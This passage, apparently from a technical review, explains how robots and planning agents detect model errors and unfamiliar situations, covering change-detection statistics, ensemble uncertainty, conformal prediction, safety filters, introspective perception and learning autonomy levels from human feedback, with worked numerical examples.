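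Mohan and colleagues did not measure an AUC for the plan-inconsistency monitor, so it is less clear how often the monitor misses changes or raises false alarms. They judged it by whether the repairs it triggered restored the agent's performance. In one such experiment, they increased gravity in Science Birds. The inconsistency score rose immediately, then fell as HYDRA adjusted the gravity in its model.

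### Choosing the threshold

Mohan and colleagues set the inconsistency thresholds by hand, after looking at the scores each game produced when nothing had changed. The thresholds cannot be reused across games, because 0.009 is a distance between poses of a cart and pole, and 2 is a number of objects. The problem also arises outside planning. Grambow, Fenner and colleagues (2025), in *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation*, observe that earlier detectors learned from data on specific robot tasks, and that nobody had shown that this approach transfers between types of task and ways of controlling the robot.

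Even a threshold that rarely causes a false alarm in one episode can be likely to cause one over many episodes. Suppose a monitor has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm in each episode, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false alarm in 100 episodes is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. To bring this down to 1 per cent, the designer would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.01 per cent per episode. While the model is still accurate, scores above such a threshold occur only once in 10,000 episodes on average, so a few dozen practice runs are too few to determine where to set it.

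In Science Birds, HYDRA declares a novelty as soon as it detects an unknown object, but otherwise only when the inconsistency score or the reward error exceeds its threshold in more than three consecutive episodes. HYDRA's model of the game is rough, and it failed some levels even before anything changed, so occasional large mismatches were to be expected. If 10 per cent of normal episodes exceeded the threshold and one were enough for an alarm, a false alarm within 100 episodes would be almost certain. Requiring four in a row reduces the chance to under 1 per cent.

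However, the agent then needs at least four episodes to detect a real change, and often many more. If a change pushes the score over the threshold in only half of episodes, the average wait for four in a row is 30 episodes. That is longer than the 23 episodes that followed the change in the Science Birds gravity experiment. The calculation also assumes that false alarms are independent. A dirty camera lens could raise the scores for a whole afternoon, and four high scores in a row would then be weak evidence that the model is wrong.

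### Adding up small errors

A run of high scores ends as soon as one score falls below the threshold, and the rule then forgets everything that came before. It also ignores how far each score was above or below. Sequential change tests use more of this information. The best known is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for monitoring production in factories. It keeps a running total S, which it updates after each new score x:

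S = max(0, previous S + x − k)

The allowance k lies between the normal average score and the average the designer wants to detect. Normal scores are mostly below k, so they pull the total back towards zero, and it cannot go lower. After a change, most scores are above k and the total climbs until it passes an alarm level h.

Suppose the inconsistency score, in thousandths, normally averages about 4, and the designer wants to detect a rise to 8. With k = 6 and h = 7, a run might go as follows, with the world changing after the fourth episode:

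| Episode | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 3 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Score minus 6 | −3 | −1 | −4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

The total passes 7 in the eighth episode, four episodes after the change. No single score reached 9, so a fixed threshold of 0.009 would have missed the change. A single score of 12 in an otherwise normal run would have caused a false alarm under the fixed threshold, but it would have raised the total only from 0 to 6, and the next few normal scores would have lowered it again.

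The same method works for slips if each outcome is weighted by how much more likely it is after the change than before. Suppose the kitchen robot tries each cup once, and three cups in ten start arriving wet, which raises the slip rate from 2 to about 25 per cent. A slip is 12.5 times as likely at the new rate, and a successful pick is about 1.3 times as likely at the old one. Taking logarithms and rounding, the robot can keep a running total that rises by 9 points for each slip and falls by 1 for each success, but never below zero, and raise the alarm when the total reaches 19.

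This rule detects the wet cups after about 13 picks on average, and raises a false alarm about once in 3,200 picks when all the cups are dry. The earlier rule of two slips in a row takes about 20 picks and raises a false alarm about once in 2,550. The running total is better on both measures because slips separated by a success still add up. But it needs at least three slips, so it takes about one pick longer than the earlier rule when every cup is wet.

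CUSUM depends on knowing the normal average score. If the true normal average in the earlier example were 6.5 instead of 4, the total would tend to climb by half a point per episode even when nothing was wrong. CUSUM also pools the scores from all situations, which is a serious weakness if the model is wrong only in some of them.

### Finding where the errors cluster

Mendoza (2017), in *Regions of Inaccurate Modeling for Robot Anomaly Detection and Model Correction*, illustrates this kind of error with a robot that putts golf balls from random places on a green. Its model gives the chance of success from each place. A bump that the robot cannot perceive makes shots from behind it less likely to succeed. The robot would sometimes miss those shots even without the bump, so no single miss is surprising, but together the misses are very unlikely under the model.

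An overall average hides such errors. Suppose a delivery robot predicts its own speed, and its errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation σ of 0.1 metres per second. In one corridor, a rough floor slows the robot by 0.1 metres per second. About a third of all normal measurements have an error at least that large. Out of 200 measurements, 10 come from the corridor, and the errors in the other 190 happen to cancel out. The average error for the building is then 0.005 metres per second, less than the 0.007 or so that chance alone would typically produce.

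Mendoza, Veloso and Simmons (2015), in *Detecting and Correcting Model Anomalies in Subspaces of Robot Planning Domains*, look for the set of situations in which the errors are hardest to explain. For any region R, they compare two explanations of the outcomes observed there: that they follow the robot's model, and that something has shifted their average by a constant amount. The score is the probability of the data under the best such shift, divided by their probability under the model. When the errors are normally distributed with the same σ everywhere, the logarithm of this ratio is

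log score(R) = (sum of the errors in R)² / (2 × number of measurements in R × σ²)

In the delivery example, the errors sum to 1 metre per second in size whether R is the corridor or the whole building:

```
whole building    1² / (2 × 200 × 0.01) = 0.25
corridor only     1² / (2 × 10 × 0.01)  = 5
```

The corridor data are about 148 times (e^5) as likely under a shift as under the model, but the data for the whole building are only about 1.3 times as likely. The mismatch is therefore much clearer when the robot considers the corridor separately.

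The robot does not know in advance that it should look at the corridor, and it can't try every region, because there are infinitely many. Mendoza and colleagues borrowed part of their solution from research on disease outbreaks, where epidemiologists search a map for areas with unusually many cases. Their algorithm searches only regions that a few numbers can describe, such as ellipses. After a new observation, it draws a small region around that observation and adds it to the regions it found earlier. It then adjusts each region to raise its score, by trying random variations and concentrating on those that score highest. The search can settle on a good region when a better one exists elsewhere.

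A region's dimensions can be any quantities the robot records, such as its speed or turning direction, and not only its position on a map. For example, using Mendoza's method, CoBot, a service robot at Carnegie Mellon University, detected that its wheels were starting to fail when it turned.

This kind of search could draw a separate tiny region around every odd observation. Mendoza and colleagues prevent this by applying a penalty to each region, equal to the logarithm of the odds against a region being anomalous before the robot has seen any data. If the designer thinks one region in a hundred is anomalous, the penalty is the logarithm of 99, or about 4.6. The corridor's score of 5 is slightly above the penalty, so the corridor still counts as anomalous.

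The search also has the problem of repeated tests. If the robot examined 100 separate regions, each with a 1 per cent chance of looking anomalous by accident, it would again have a 63 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Running the same search on data from normal operation shows how high scores get without a real anomaly, which helps in choosing a threshold. In one set of experiments with CoBot, Mendoza set the threshold at twice the highest score from normal operation.

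Mendoza and colleagues tested the method on a team of soccer robots trying to keep the ball away from opponents. The robots' model predicted whether a pass would succeed from how soon each team could reach the ball, without information about the opponents' particular strengths and weaknesses. The algorithm searched for regions in five dimensions: an opponent's position and velocity relative to the ball (two dimensions each) and the speed of the kick. When the robots corrected their predictions inside the regions it found, failed passes in simulation fell by about 10 per cent over the first 50 passes and by about 40 per cent within a few hundred. This is fast enough to be useful, since a 20-minute game allows at most about 540 passes. Shorter tests with real robots showed a similar trend. Some of the regions were caused by the designers' mistakes in calculating how long robots take to reach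 the ball.

The search becomes much harder with more dimensions, so Mendoza's dissertation adds a step that first picks out a few promising quantities, on the assumption that any one fault depends on only a few. In a test on a simulated spacecraft landing, with 25 sensor readings and 4 control inputs at every moment, NASA researchers planted 12 anomalies without telling Mendoza what they were. The method found nine of them every time, found two others some of the time, and always missed one.

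Mendoza and colleagues used the method only to detect shifts in the average. A corridor that made the robot's speed more erratic without changing its average could go undetected. Mendoza considers the method straightforward to extend to such cases.

For the kitchen robot, searching for regions has an advantage over every check that relies on the model's existing predicates. If the wet cups usually stand beside the sink, slips will cluster there, and the robot can discover that its pick rule is unreliable near the sink without a concept of water. But it still needs some recorded quantity that correlates with wetness. If wet and dry cups are mixed all over the table, and the robot has already learned to expect a 25 per cent failure rate, the slip rate in every region it can draw will be close to what the model predicts.

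## How can a learned model tell that it is outside its experience?

The checks and scores in the last two sections compare a prediction with an outcome, so the robot can find an error only after acting. With a learned model, the robot can also try to judge a prediction before acting, by estimating the model's epistemic uncertainty. An ordinary neural network does not provide this estimate. If its input describes an object unlike anything in its training data, it still outputs a prediction in the same form as for a familiar cup.

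### Comparing several networks

The most common estimate comes from an ensemble, which is a set of networks that learn from the same data but start from different random settings. Where the data are plentiful, training pushes all the networks towards the same answer. Where there are no data, their answers depend on accidents of training and tend to differ. Suppose five networks predict how high an object will be after the kitchen robot lifts it:

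| | Five predictions (cm) | Average | Spread (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar cup | 10, 10.2, 9.9, 10.1, 9.8 | 10 | 0.14 |
| Unfamiliar object | 4, 15, 9, 22, 11 | 12.2 | 6 |

A planner could reject any action for which the spread is more than, say, 1 cm.

Disagreement between networks is different from noise. Each network can predict a range as well as a best guess. If a jerky motor made the height vary at random by about 3 cm, five well-trained networks would all predict 10 cm, give or take 3. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) separates disagreement from noise using entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. The method pools the networks' predictions into one distribution, calculates its entropy, and subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions. If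 all the networks predict the same range, the result is zero, however wide the range.

Suppose all five networks learned only from dry cups, and the robot is about to lift a wet one. If the input doesn't indicate that the cup is wet, it is the same as the input for a dry cup, so all five networks predict about 10 cm. The spread is again 0.14, but the cup slips and stays on the table. More networks would not help, because they would learn from the same records.

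Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, produced this kind of error in a simulation of a car avoiding an obstacle. They trained a model on 1,500 drives and then added a slippery zone where the car went 1.5 times as fast. The ensemble's disagreement hardly changed when the car entered the zone, and it stayed below the alarm threshold until the car hit the obstacle. They also mapped the disagreement across different positions and headings, and found no noticeable difference between inside and outside the zone.

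### When a prediction runs many steps ahead

Ensembles became a standard tool in the late 2010s, mostly for models that predict a few physical quantities, such as the angles of a robot's joints. Many newer models compress each camera image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predict the next latent state. To predict further ahead, they use each prediction as the input to the next, so errors can build up.

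Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues examined whether disagreement still tracks the error in such models in *Biased Dreams* (2026). They trained models on four simulated movement tasks, had them predict 50 steps ahead, and used disagreement among five networks to measure the uncertainty of each step. When a prediction started from an unfamiliar situation, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the level of familiar situations, while the error in the predicted body positions kept growing. When a prediction started from a familiar situation, the error also grew, but disagreement stayed low.

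Berger and colleagues think the predicted sequences drift towards situations that are common in the training data. In the kitchen, such a model might predict an odd wobble as a cup starts to slip and, a few steps later, a cup held firmly in the hand. The five networks have seen many firmly held cups, so they agree. The evidence for this explanation comes from two-dimensional plots of selected runs, so it is weaker than the evidence that disagreement does not reliably track error.

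### Scoring how familiar something looks

A density score measures how common a situation was in the training data. The simplest version fits a bell curve to that data. If the cups in the data weighed 300 grams on average, with a standard deviation of 50, a pan weighing 1.2 kilograms is 18 standard deviations from the average and clearly unfamiliar. Latent states rarely follow a single bell curve, so newer methods use neural networks to learn which states are plausible.

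*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast et al., 2026) trains a network on pairs of successive latent states from real records. It adds random noise to the second state of each pair, and the network learns which way to move the noisy state to make it plausible again. After training, the network does the same for states that a model has predicted. The further a predicted state seems from any plausible successor of the current one, the more suspect it is. The latent state describes the scene patch by patch, so MEND also shows which parts of the scene look wrong.

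Alrasheed and colleagues tested MEND on two simulated navigation tasks, counting predictions with above-median error as wrong. MEND identified the wrong predictions with an AUC of 0.80 on one task and 0.69 on the other, compared with 0.65 and 0.63 for a bell curve. Moving each prediction in the direction MEND indicated reduced single-step error by 6.4 and 3.0 per cent. The gains were small partly because some wrong predictions are plausible states, so MEND has no basis for correcting them.

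This is a serious limitation for the kitchen robot. If the cup is wet, MEND would not flag the prediction that it will end up in the robot's hand, because a cup in the hand is a plausible thing to see after a pick. MEND's score also does not take the robot's action as an input, and adding it did not improve detection in these tasks.

Detection also depends on what is scored. Seo and colleagues trained a model of a simulated car on 1,000 drives that never entered a forbidden region, then used several uncertainty scores to identify unsafe states. A density score based only on the predicted state identified 56 per cent of them, because the model tended to predict familiar-looking states even in unfamiliar situations. Scoring the current state and the action together raised this to 87 per cent, and ensemble disagreement reached 95 per cent.

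A reconstruction score measures how much an image changes when a network compresses and then rebuilds it. The network learns to rebuild the kinds of image it was trained on, so a large change suggests that the image is unfamiliar. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) reports that, when shown an unfamiliar maze, such a network can put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training data. The squared error of the rebuilt images was roughly a hundred times as large across ten unfamiliar tasks as across ten familiar ones.

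Hansen and Wang apply the same idea to predictions. They turn a predicted latent state into an image, compress the image back into a latent state, and measure how much it has changed. They also measure how much a prediction shifts while the model refines it, and how much it varies when the model starts from different random noise. All three scores are higher when the scene contains a lot of movement, so Hansen and Wang divide them by the usual amount of movement.

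On 9,000 video sequences that the model had not seen, each score's rank correlation with prediction error was about 0.8 in magnitude, where 1 would be a perfect match. Errors were concentrated in situations with little training data, and Hansen and Wang conclude that false but plausible predictions come mainly from missing data. However, the sequences came from the same 200 simulated tasks as the training data. The result therefore shows that the scores can identify situations with little training data within familiar tasks, but not that they would detect a change in how the simulated world works. Training data were also missing for Cao and Bansal's slippery zone, and the ensemble gave no warning there.

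### Training a network to predict the error

Another approach is to train a second network to predict when the first will be wrong. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) does this for models that generate a video of what a robot's actions will lead to. These models can have billions of parameters, so a true ensemble would take a great deal of computation. The paper's method, C3, instead adds a smaller network that takes the video model's internal activity as input and outputs, for each small part of each frame, the probability that the error will be below a chosen limit.

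C3 learns these probabilities from a penalty that is smallest, on average, when they are right. One version of the penalty is (q − y)², where q is the stated probability and y is 1 if that part of the video was accurate and 0 if it was not. If 70 per cent of a certain kind of prediction are accurate, the average penalty is 0.21 when q is 0.7, but overconfidence raises it to 0.25 when q is 0.9 and 0.30 when q is 1.

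Mei and colleagues found that C3 was fairly well calibrated. On DROID, a large and varied collection of robot recordings, its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 7 percentage points on average. But a well-calibrated model's confidence may not help distinguish good predictions from bad ones. If a quarter of the kitchen robot's picks fail, 75 per cent confidence in every pick is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help the robot identify which cups are wet.

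C3's confidence tended to fall as the error grew, as it should, but the relationship was weak. The correlation was −0.15 on DROID, and −0.17 or −0.37 on a second dataset, Bridge, depending on the version of C3. Mei and colleagues also generated several videos from the same model and measured how much they differed. This tracked the error slightly better than C3 did in the same comparison, with a correlation of 0.42 against −0.36, but it takes more computation.

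To test C3 outside its training data, Mei and colleagues recorded 50 runs on a real robot with strange backgrounds, different lighting, extra clutter, new target objects, or things such as a towel attached to the gripper. The average calibration gap was about 10 percentage points, not much worse than on familiar data. But a camera could see all of these changes, and they chose attachments that did not noticeably alter how the robot moved. The test therefore gives little evidence about a change like the slippery zone. C3's theoretical guarantee of calibration also holds only within the training distribution.

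### Turning a score into a guarantee

All these scores need a threshold, which conformal prediction can set from past results. Suppose the robot has recorded 99 errors in its predictions of lifted height, and the 90th smallest is 1.3 cm. If conditions have not changed, the next error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It will exceed 1.3 cm only if it takes one of the top ten places, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being within the limit. In general, to get a probability of 1 − α from N past errors, the robot uses the ⌈(1 − α)(N + 1)⌉th smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up.

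Conformal prediction works for any model, because a bad model gets a wide limit. Its main requirement is that the old and new cases be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Successive moments in one run usually fail this requirement, so Seo and colleagues reduce each run to a single number before setting their threshold for ensemble disagreement. The next section discusses the use of conformal prediction with planners built on language models.

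The guarantee fails when the world changes because new errors no longer come from the same source as the old ones. If the robot recorded its 99 errors with dry cups but all of today's cups are wet, 80 per cent of them will slip. The 1.3 cm limit will then hold at most 20 per cent of the time, and the calculation will not show that anything is wrong.

Even in an unchanged world, the guarantee covers only the average over all cases. If one cup in ten has always been wet, the limit could hold for every dry cup and fail for every wet one, and still be right 90 per cent of the time. Seo and colleagues use conformal prediction to set an alarm threshold that limits false alarms on familiar runs. This method can't guarantee how many unfamiliar cases the alarm will catch, because they have no unfamiliar examples to calibrate it with.

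Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, keeps adjusting the limit as new errors arrive. Cao and Bansal use it with a target of 20 per cent misses, where a miss is an error larger than the limit. After each step, they update the working value of α:

new α = old α + 0.05 × (0.2 − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the error exceeded the limit and 0 otherwise. Each miss lowers α by 0.04, which tends to widen the limit, and each success raises it by 0.01. However the world changes, the share of misses over T steps stays within 17/T of the target. This is 10 percentage points after 170 steps, or about 11 seconds for a robot that takes 15 steps a second. The guarantee covers only the share of misses, so a robot meets the target exactly if it predicts four uneventful steps correctly and fails to predict the fifth, in which the cup falls.

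### Why planners find a model's errors

Because a planner searches for the action with the best predicted result, it can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Towards Safe World Models*.

A planner can overestimate the value of its chosen plan even if its model is right on average. For example, if it compares 100 plans that would each earn 50 points, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10, the highest estimate will be about 75 points on average. The chosen plan will still earn 50. Comparing more plans increases the average overestimate, from about 15 points with 10 plans to about 39 with 10,000.

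Berger and colleagues found that their models systematically overestimated rewards when predicting many steps ahead without new observations, compared with what the same actions earned in the simulator. The researchers suggest this is because successful behaviour is common in the training data, so predictions that drift towards familiar situations also drift towards success.

By carrying out a plan, the robot may discover that its model was too optimistic. Excessive pessimism can last longer, as with DreamerV2 and the harmless lava.

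A common remedy is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty. Suppose the kitchen robot wants to lift one of the two objects in the first table as high as possible. If its planner compares only the average predictions, it chooses the unfamiliar object, at 12.2 cm, over the familiar cup, at 10 cm. If the planner subtracts the spread from each average, the cup scores 9.86 and the unfamiliar object about 6.2, so it chooses the cup.

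But the penalty works only if the networks' predictions disagree where the model is wrong. If all five networks share an optimistic error about an action, that action gets a high score and almost no penalty, so the planner favors it. The drift that Berger and colleagues describe is a particular problem here because it can raise the predicted reward and lower the disagreement at the same time.

### Learning where a model can be trusted

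A robot can learn from experience where its model has been wrong, instead of measuring uncertainty inside the model. *Learning Model Preconditions for Planning with Multiple Models* (LaGrassa and Kroemer, 2022) trains a separate network, a model deviation estimator, to predict how far the real result of an action will be from the model's prediction. The model's precondition is the set of situations and actions for which the predicted deviation is below a tolerance. It is similar to an action's precondition, but it specifies when the planner can trust the prediction rather than when the robot can act.

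LaGrassa and Kroemer's robot places steel rods in a box or a drawer. One of its models predicts quickly by assuming that a rod stays fixed in the gripper, but a heavy rod can rotate or fall. The robot also has a slower simulator, which can be wrong in other ways. For each action, the simplest version of the planner uses the fastest model whose precondition holds. If no model is good enough, it leaves that action out of the search.

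LaGrassa and Kroemer penalise underestimates of the deviation more heavily in training, because an underestimate can lead the robot to carry out a bad plan, while an overestimate only makes the planner more cautious. Suppose a quarter of all cups are wet, slip and end up 10 cm below the predicted height, and the estimator cannot tell which ones are wet. If it treats both kinds of error equally, it will learn to predict a deviation of 2.5 cm for every cup. If underestimates count three times as much, it will predict 5 cm. With a tolerance of 3 cm, the first estimator would allow every pick and the second would reject every pick, including those of dry cups.

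LaGrassa and Kroemer compare their method with earlier work on rope, which is hard to model because it bends. In that work, Mitrano and colleagues trained a classifier to predict where a simple model of the rope would be reliable, using a more accurate simulator as the ground truth. LaGrassa and Kroemer use real-world data instead, because the simulator may also be wrong. Mistakes also matter more in their tasks, because a robot can usually recover from a bad move with a rope, but a rod may land where the gripper can't pick it up.

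Collecting real examples takes a lot of work, so *Task-Oriented Active Learning of Model Preconditions for Inaccurate Dynamics Models* (2024) describes how a robot can choose which trajectories to try when learning a precondition.

*Planning and Execution using Inaccurate Models with Provable Guarantees* (Vemula, Oza and colleagues, 2020) introduced CMAX, which needs no separate training. In one of the paper's examples, a robot crosses a grid with some icy cells. Its model predicts that each move takes the robot one cell, but on ice a move to the left or right takes it two. Whenever a result differs from the prediction, CMAX gives that action in that cell a very high cost, equal to the number of cells in the grid. It then replans with the same model, and the new plan avoids the action if there is another way to the goal.

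Vemula and colleagues prove that the robot will reach the goal as long as there is always a route that avoids every action the model has already mispredicted. If the planner can search the whole grid before each move, and its initial estimates of the distance to the goal are suitable, the robot needs at most S × (X + 1) steps, where S is the number of cells and X the number of wrong predictions in the model (700 steps for 100 cells and 6 wrong predictions). In large or continuous spaces, CMAX also penalises the same action in nearby situations.

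The condition fails if every route to the goal crosses the ice. *CMAX++* (2020) describes a version that does not need a route around the ice. However, its guarantee assumes that the model never overestimates the cost of reaching the goal, and the limit rises to S³ steps, or a million for the same grid.

CMAX handles ice without a concept of ice because the ice stays in the same place. The wet cup is harder because CMAX assumes that an action always has the same result in the same state, and the kitchen model represents wet and dry cups as the same state. After one slip, the planner would avoid picking up any cup in that state, wet or dry.

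### Overriding an unsafe action

A safety filter checks each action that a planner or a person proposes, and replaces it if it looks too risky. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built one that works with latent states. A classifier learns from examples which states count as failures, such as a toppled tower. The filter uses the learned model to work out how close the robot would come to failure after the proposed action, even if it did its best to avoid failing from then on. If the robot would come too close, the filter substitutes a safer action.

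The filter depends on the model's predictions. In an example from Seo and colleagues, a simulated car drives into a forbidden region that is missing from the training data, and the model predicts that the car will jump to a safe place. Their version of the filter, UNISafe, therefore treats high ensemble disagreement as another kind of failure to avoid.

Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe on a simulated robot arm that had to pull out the middle block of three and leave the top one resting on the bottom one. Over 1,000 starting positions, the arm failed 41 per cent of the time with no filter, 30 per cent with the original filter and 20 per cent with UNISafe. UNISafe left 8 per cent of attempts unfinished, compared with 1 per cent for the original filter. A version that did not separate disagreement from noise failed slightly less often, at 18 per cent, but left 28 per cent of attempts unfinished.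 UNISafe also reduced collapses when they replayed 50 failed attempts at the block game Jenga on a real robot.

UNISafe is the ensemble-based filter that failed in Cao and Bansal's slippery zone. At each step, their alternative filter measures the distance between the latent state that the model predicted and the one that the latest camera image implies. It uses adaptive conformal inference to set a limit based on recent distances, then checks the most dangerous state within that limit of the next prediction. When the car entered the slippery zone, the measured distance rose sharply, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle in time.

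Cao and Bansal then tried the filters on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. They replayed recorded failures and counted how many each filter prevented. When the recording included a sudden jerk, both UNISafe and the new filter prevented many failures. When the model received images ten steps (about two-thirds of a second) old, the best of the other filters prevented only half as many as the new one. Each condition had 20 failed recordings, so the exact difference is uncertain.

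The new filter can react only after the model starts making errors. The car had time to turn because it entered the slippery zone before reaching the obstacle. With a wet cup, the predicted and observed states may match until the cup slips. The comparison also relies on the network that turns camera images into latent states. If that network replaces an unfamiliar scene with a familiar one, as in Hansen and Wang's maze, the two states can match even though neither describes where the robot is.

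## How does an agent monitor its own perception and competence?

A faulty vision network can hide the mismatches a robot is looking for, so the robot also needs a way to check itself. In introspective monitoring, an agent tracks how well its own perception, reasoning and skills are working and tries to predict when they will fail.

### Programs that check their own reasoning

Meta-AQUA, a story-understanding program from the 1990s, kept a record of its own reasoning. When it misunderstood a story, it used the record to work out what had gone wrong and what it needed to learn. MIDCA, a later design, applies the same idea to agents that act. Its first level perceives, plans and acts, and its second level checks a trace of what the first level did against expectations about the reasoning. For example, an agent that had a goal before planning should have a plan afterwards. If it doesn't, the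 second level can switch to a different planner. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), a review, argues that monitoring, including a log or a guardrail, does little until its diagnosis can change how the agent reasons.

In *Computational Metacognition*, Cox, Mohammad and colleagues (2021) tested MIDCA on a simulated gardener that must kill invasive plants and preserve native ones. Its rule for spraying herbicide omits the fact that the spray also kills plants in neighbouring squares. When a native plant dies, the first level registers the mismatch and looks for an explanation, but finds none. This violates the second level's expectation that every mismatch will be explained. The second level then retrieves a stored pattern that fits the case: the agent sprayed and nobody else was nearby, so its knowledge of spraying must be incomplete. It sets a goal of learning a better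 rule, and a learning algorithm works out the missing effect from the failed plans.

The gardener that corrected its rule achieved more of its goals than one that could not learn and kept the original rule. Because of that difference in learning, the experiment shows the value of a better rule more clearly than the value of a second level. MIDCA also checks only whether an explanation exists. Cox and colleagues point out that if another gardener had been spraying nearby, the first level would have used that gardener as the explanation, and the second level would have had nothing to investigate. The same would happen with the kitchen robot that attributed its slips to a worn gripper.

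### Predicting where vision will fail

MIDCA's second level reacts to reasoning that has already failed. Introspective perception tries to predict, from an input image, whether the vision system will fail on it. *Introspective Perception* (2016) argued that a separate network given the raw sensor data could predict these failures better than the vision system's own uncertainty could.

*Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2023) develops the idea of predicting perception errors into a general method. A perception program takes an image and estimates some quantity, such as the distance to a wall. The likely size of the error in this estimate depends on the image. An introspection network learns to predict the distribution of the error from the image. It needs no access to the program's inner workings, so it can monitor either a neural network or a hand-written program.

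Training requires many examples of errors, which the robot collects without human labelling in two ways. The first is to compare the program's output with that of a better sensor. If a pair of ordinary cameras puts the wall 2 metres away and a depth camera puts it at 3, the robot records an error of 1 metre for that image. Only a few robots in a fleet need the expensive sensor. The second is to check an earlier estimate of an object's position against a later one, which is usually more accurate because the robot has seen the object from several positions.

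Rabiee and Biswas applied this to a program that tracks a robot's position by following points from one image to the next. The network learned to rate points on reflections, passing pedestrians and the robot's own shadow as unreliable, though nobody had listed these as problems. In real-world tests chosen to be difficult, the average distance between tracking failures rose from 357 to 621 metres. On a standard set of easier driving recordings, the average position error did not change. Performance was worse in two simulated runs with fast turns, because the network rejected unreliable points when there were few others to replace them.

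They also compared how well an introspection network and an ensemble of three networks, the method described in the last section, predicted large errors in estimated distance. Both learned from a simulated city, and the researchers then tested them in a simulated neighbourhood new to both. On the F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, the introspection network fell from 0.69 in the city to 0.65 in the neighbourhood, while the ensemble stayed at 0.72. The introspection network's probabilities fitted the actual errors better in both places, and it needs less computation. The choice between them therefore depends partly on whether the planner needs a yes-or-no warning or a probability.

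### Using the warnings to choose a route

A wrong distance estimate matters only if it affects what the robot does. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2021) describes a route planner, CPIP, that takes this into account. Its map is a network of places joined by paths, and each path has a travel time and a probability of each kind of failure. Catastrophic failures, such as collisions, end the task, while others leave the robot stuck until someone helps.

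CPIP uses an introspection network to pick out the parts of an image where the distance estimates are likely to be wrong. Two more networks then predict whether those parts will cause a navigation failure, one using all the parts together and the other using each part separately. CPIP accepts a warning only if both networks support it.

The planner weighs the risk of failure against the extra time a detour takes. Suppose a corridor with a glass wall takes 60 seconds, a detour takes 90, and getting help after a failure takes 600. With a 1 per cent chance of failure, the corridor takes 60 + 0.01 × 600 = 66 seconds on average, so the robot uses it. With a 10 per cent chance, the average rises to 120 seconds, and the robot takes the detour.

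After each trip along a path, CPIP updates the chance of failure by Bayes' rule, using the logarithm of the odds:

new log odds = old log odds + log odds from the latest images − starting log odds

If the robot starts at 1 per cent for every path, and the networks output 50 per cent for the glass corridor, its estimate becomes 50 per cent after one trip. A second trip with the same output raises it to 99 per cent. The formula treats the two trips as independent evidence, but both outputs come from the same networks and the same wall. If the first output was wrong, the second probably is too, and the robot will avoid a safe corridor.

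In simulation, CPIP completed 97 of 100 tasks in a new environment. A planner that only counted past failures on each path completed 83, because it had to fail at a place before it could learn to avoid it. A real robot driving around a whole floor of a building completed all 20 tasks with CPIP and 16 with the failure-counting planner. Rabiee and colleagues also trained a network to predict navigation failures directly from whole images. It did about as well as CPIP in a familiar environment and much worse in a new one. They attribute the worse result to a shortage of training data, since robots rarely have serious accidents, whereas errors in estimated distance are common and the robot can label them itself.

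CPIP correctly predicted over 70 per cent of each kind of failure. Most of its errors involved causes that looked very different from its training examples.

### Learning from people how much to do alone

Another way to learn about a robot's limits is to record when people step in. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, describe robots that choose a level of autonomy along with each action:

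| Level | What the person does | What the robot learns from |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | Performs the action | – |
| Verified | Approves the action beforehand | Approval or refusal |
| Supervised | Watches, and takes over if necessary | An override, or none |
| Unsupervised | Nothing | – |

The robot estimates how likely each human response is and chooses the level of autonomy with the lowest expected cost, which includes the person's time. Suppose watching the robot open a door takes 5 seconds, taking over adds 40, and opening the door for the robot takes 20. If people take over half the time, supervised autonomy takes an average of 5 + 0.5 × 40 = 25 seconds, so it is better to let the person open the door. If they take over one time in ten, it takes an average of 9 seconds, so supervised autonomy is better. If the robot has not been allowed to use a level, it must get permission before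 it can learn how people respond at that level.

In a repeated simulated delivery task, the robot asked for approval for 46 per cent of its actions in the first episode. By episode 150, after about 275 pieces of feedback, it performed 87.5 per cent of its actions unsupervised and left the rest to a person. The simulated person made only occasional errors, and Basich and colleagues stress that such a system is only as competent as the person believes it to be. If people wrongly trust the robot with wet cups, it learns to carry them without asking. Once it works unsupervised, nobody gives it feedback, so it lacks this evidence if the world later changes and the evidence would be useful.

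Feedback can also reveal that the robot's description of the world is too coarse. For example, if a robot can push doors open but cannot pull them, and its model does not distinguish the two, a person who approves only push doors will seem to answer at random. In *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato et al., 2020), if the robot has met the same situation at least 30 times and still cannot confidently predict the person's response, it searches its unused sensor data for something that correlates with the responses. It adds the best candidate to its model if that improves its predictions on feedback it has set aside.

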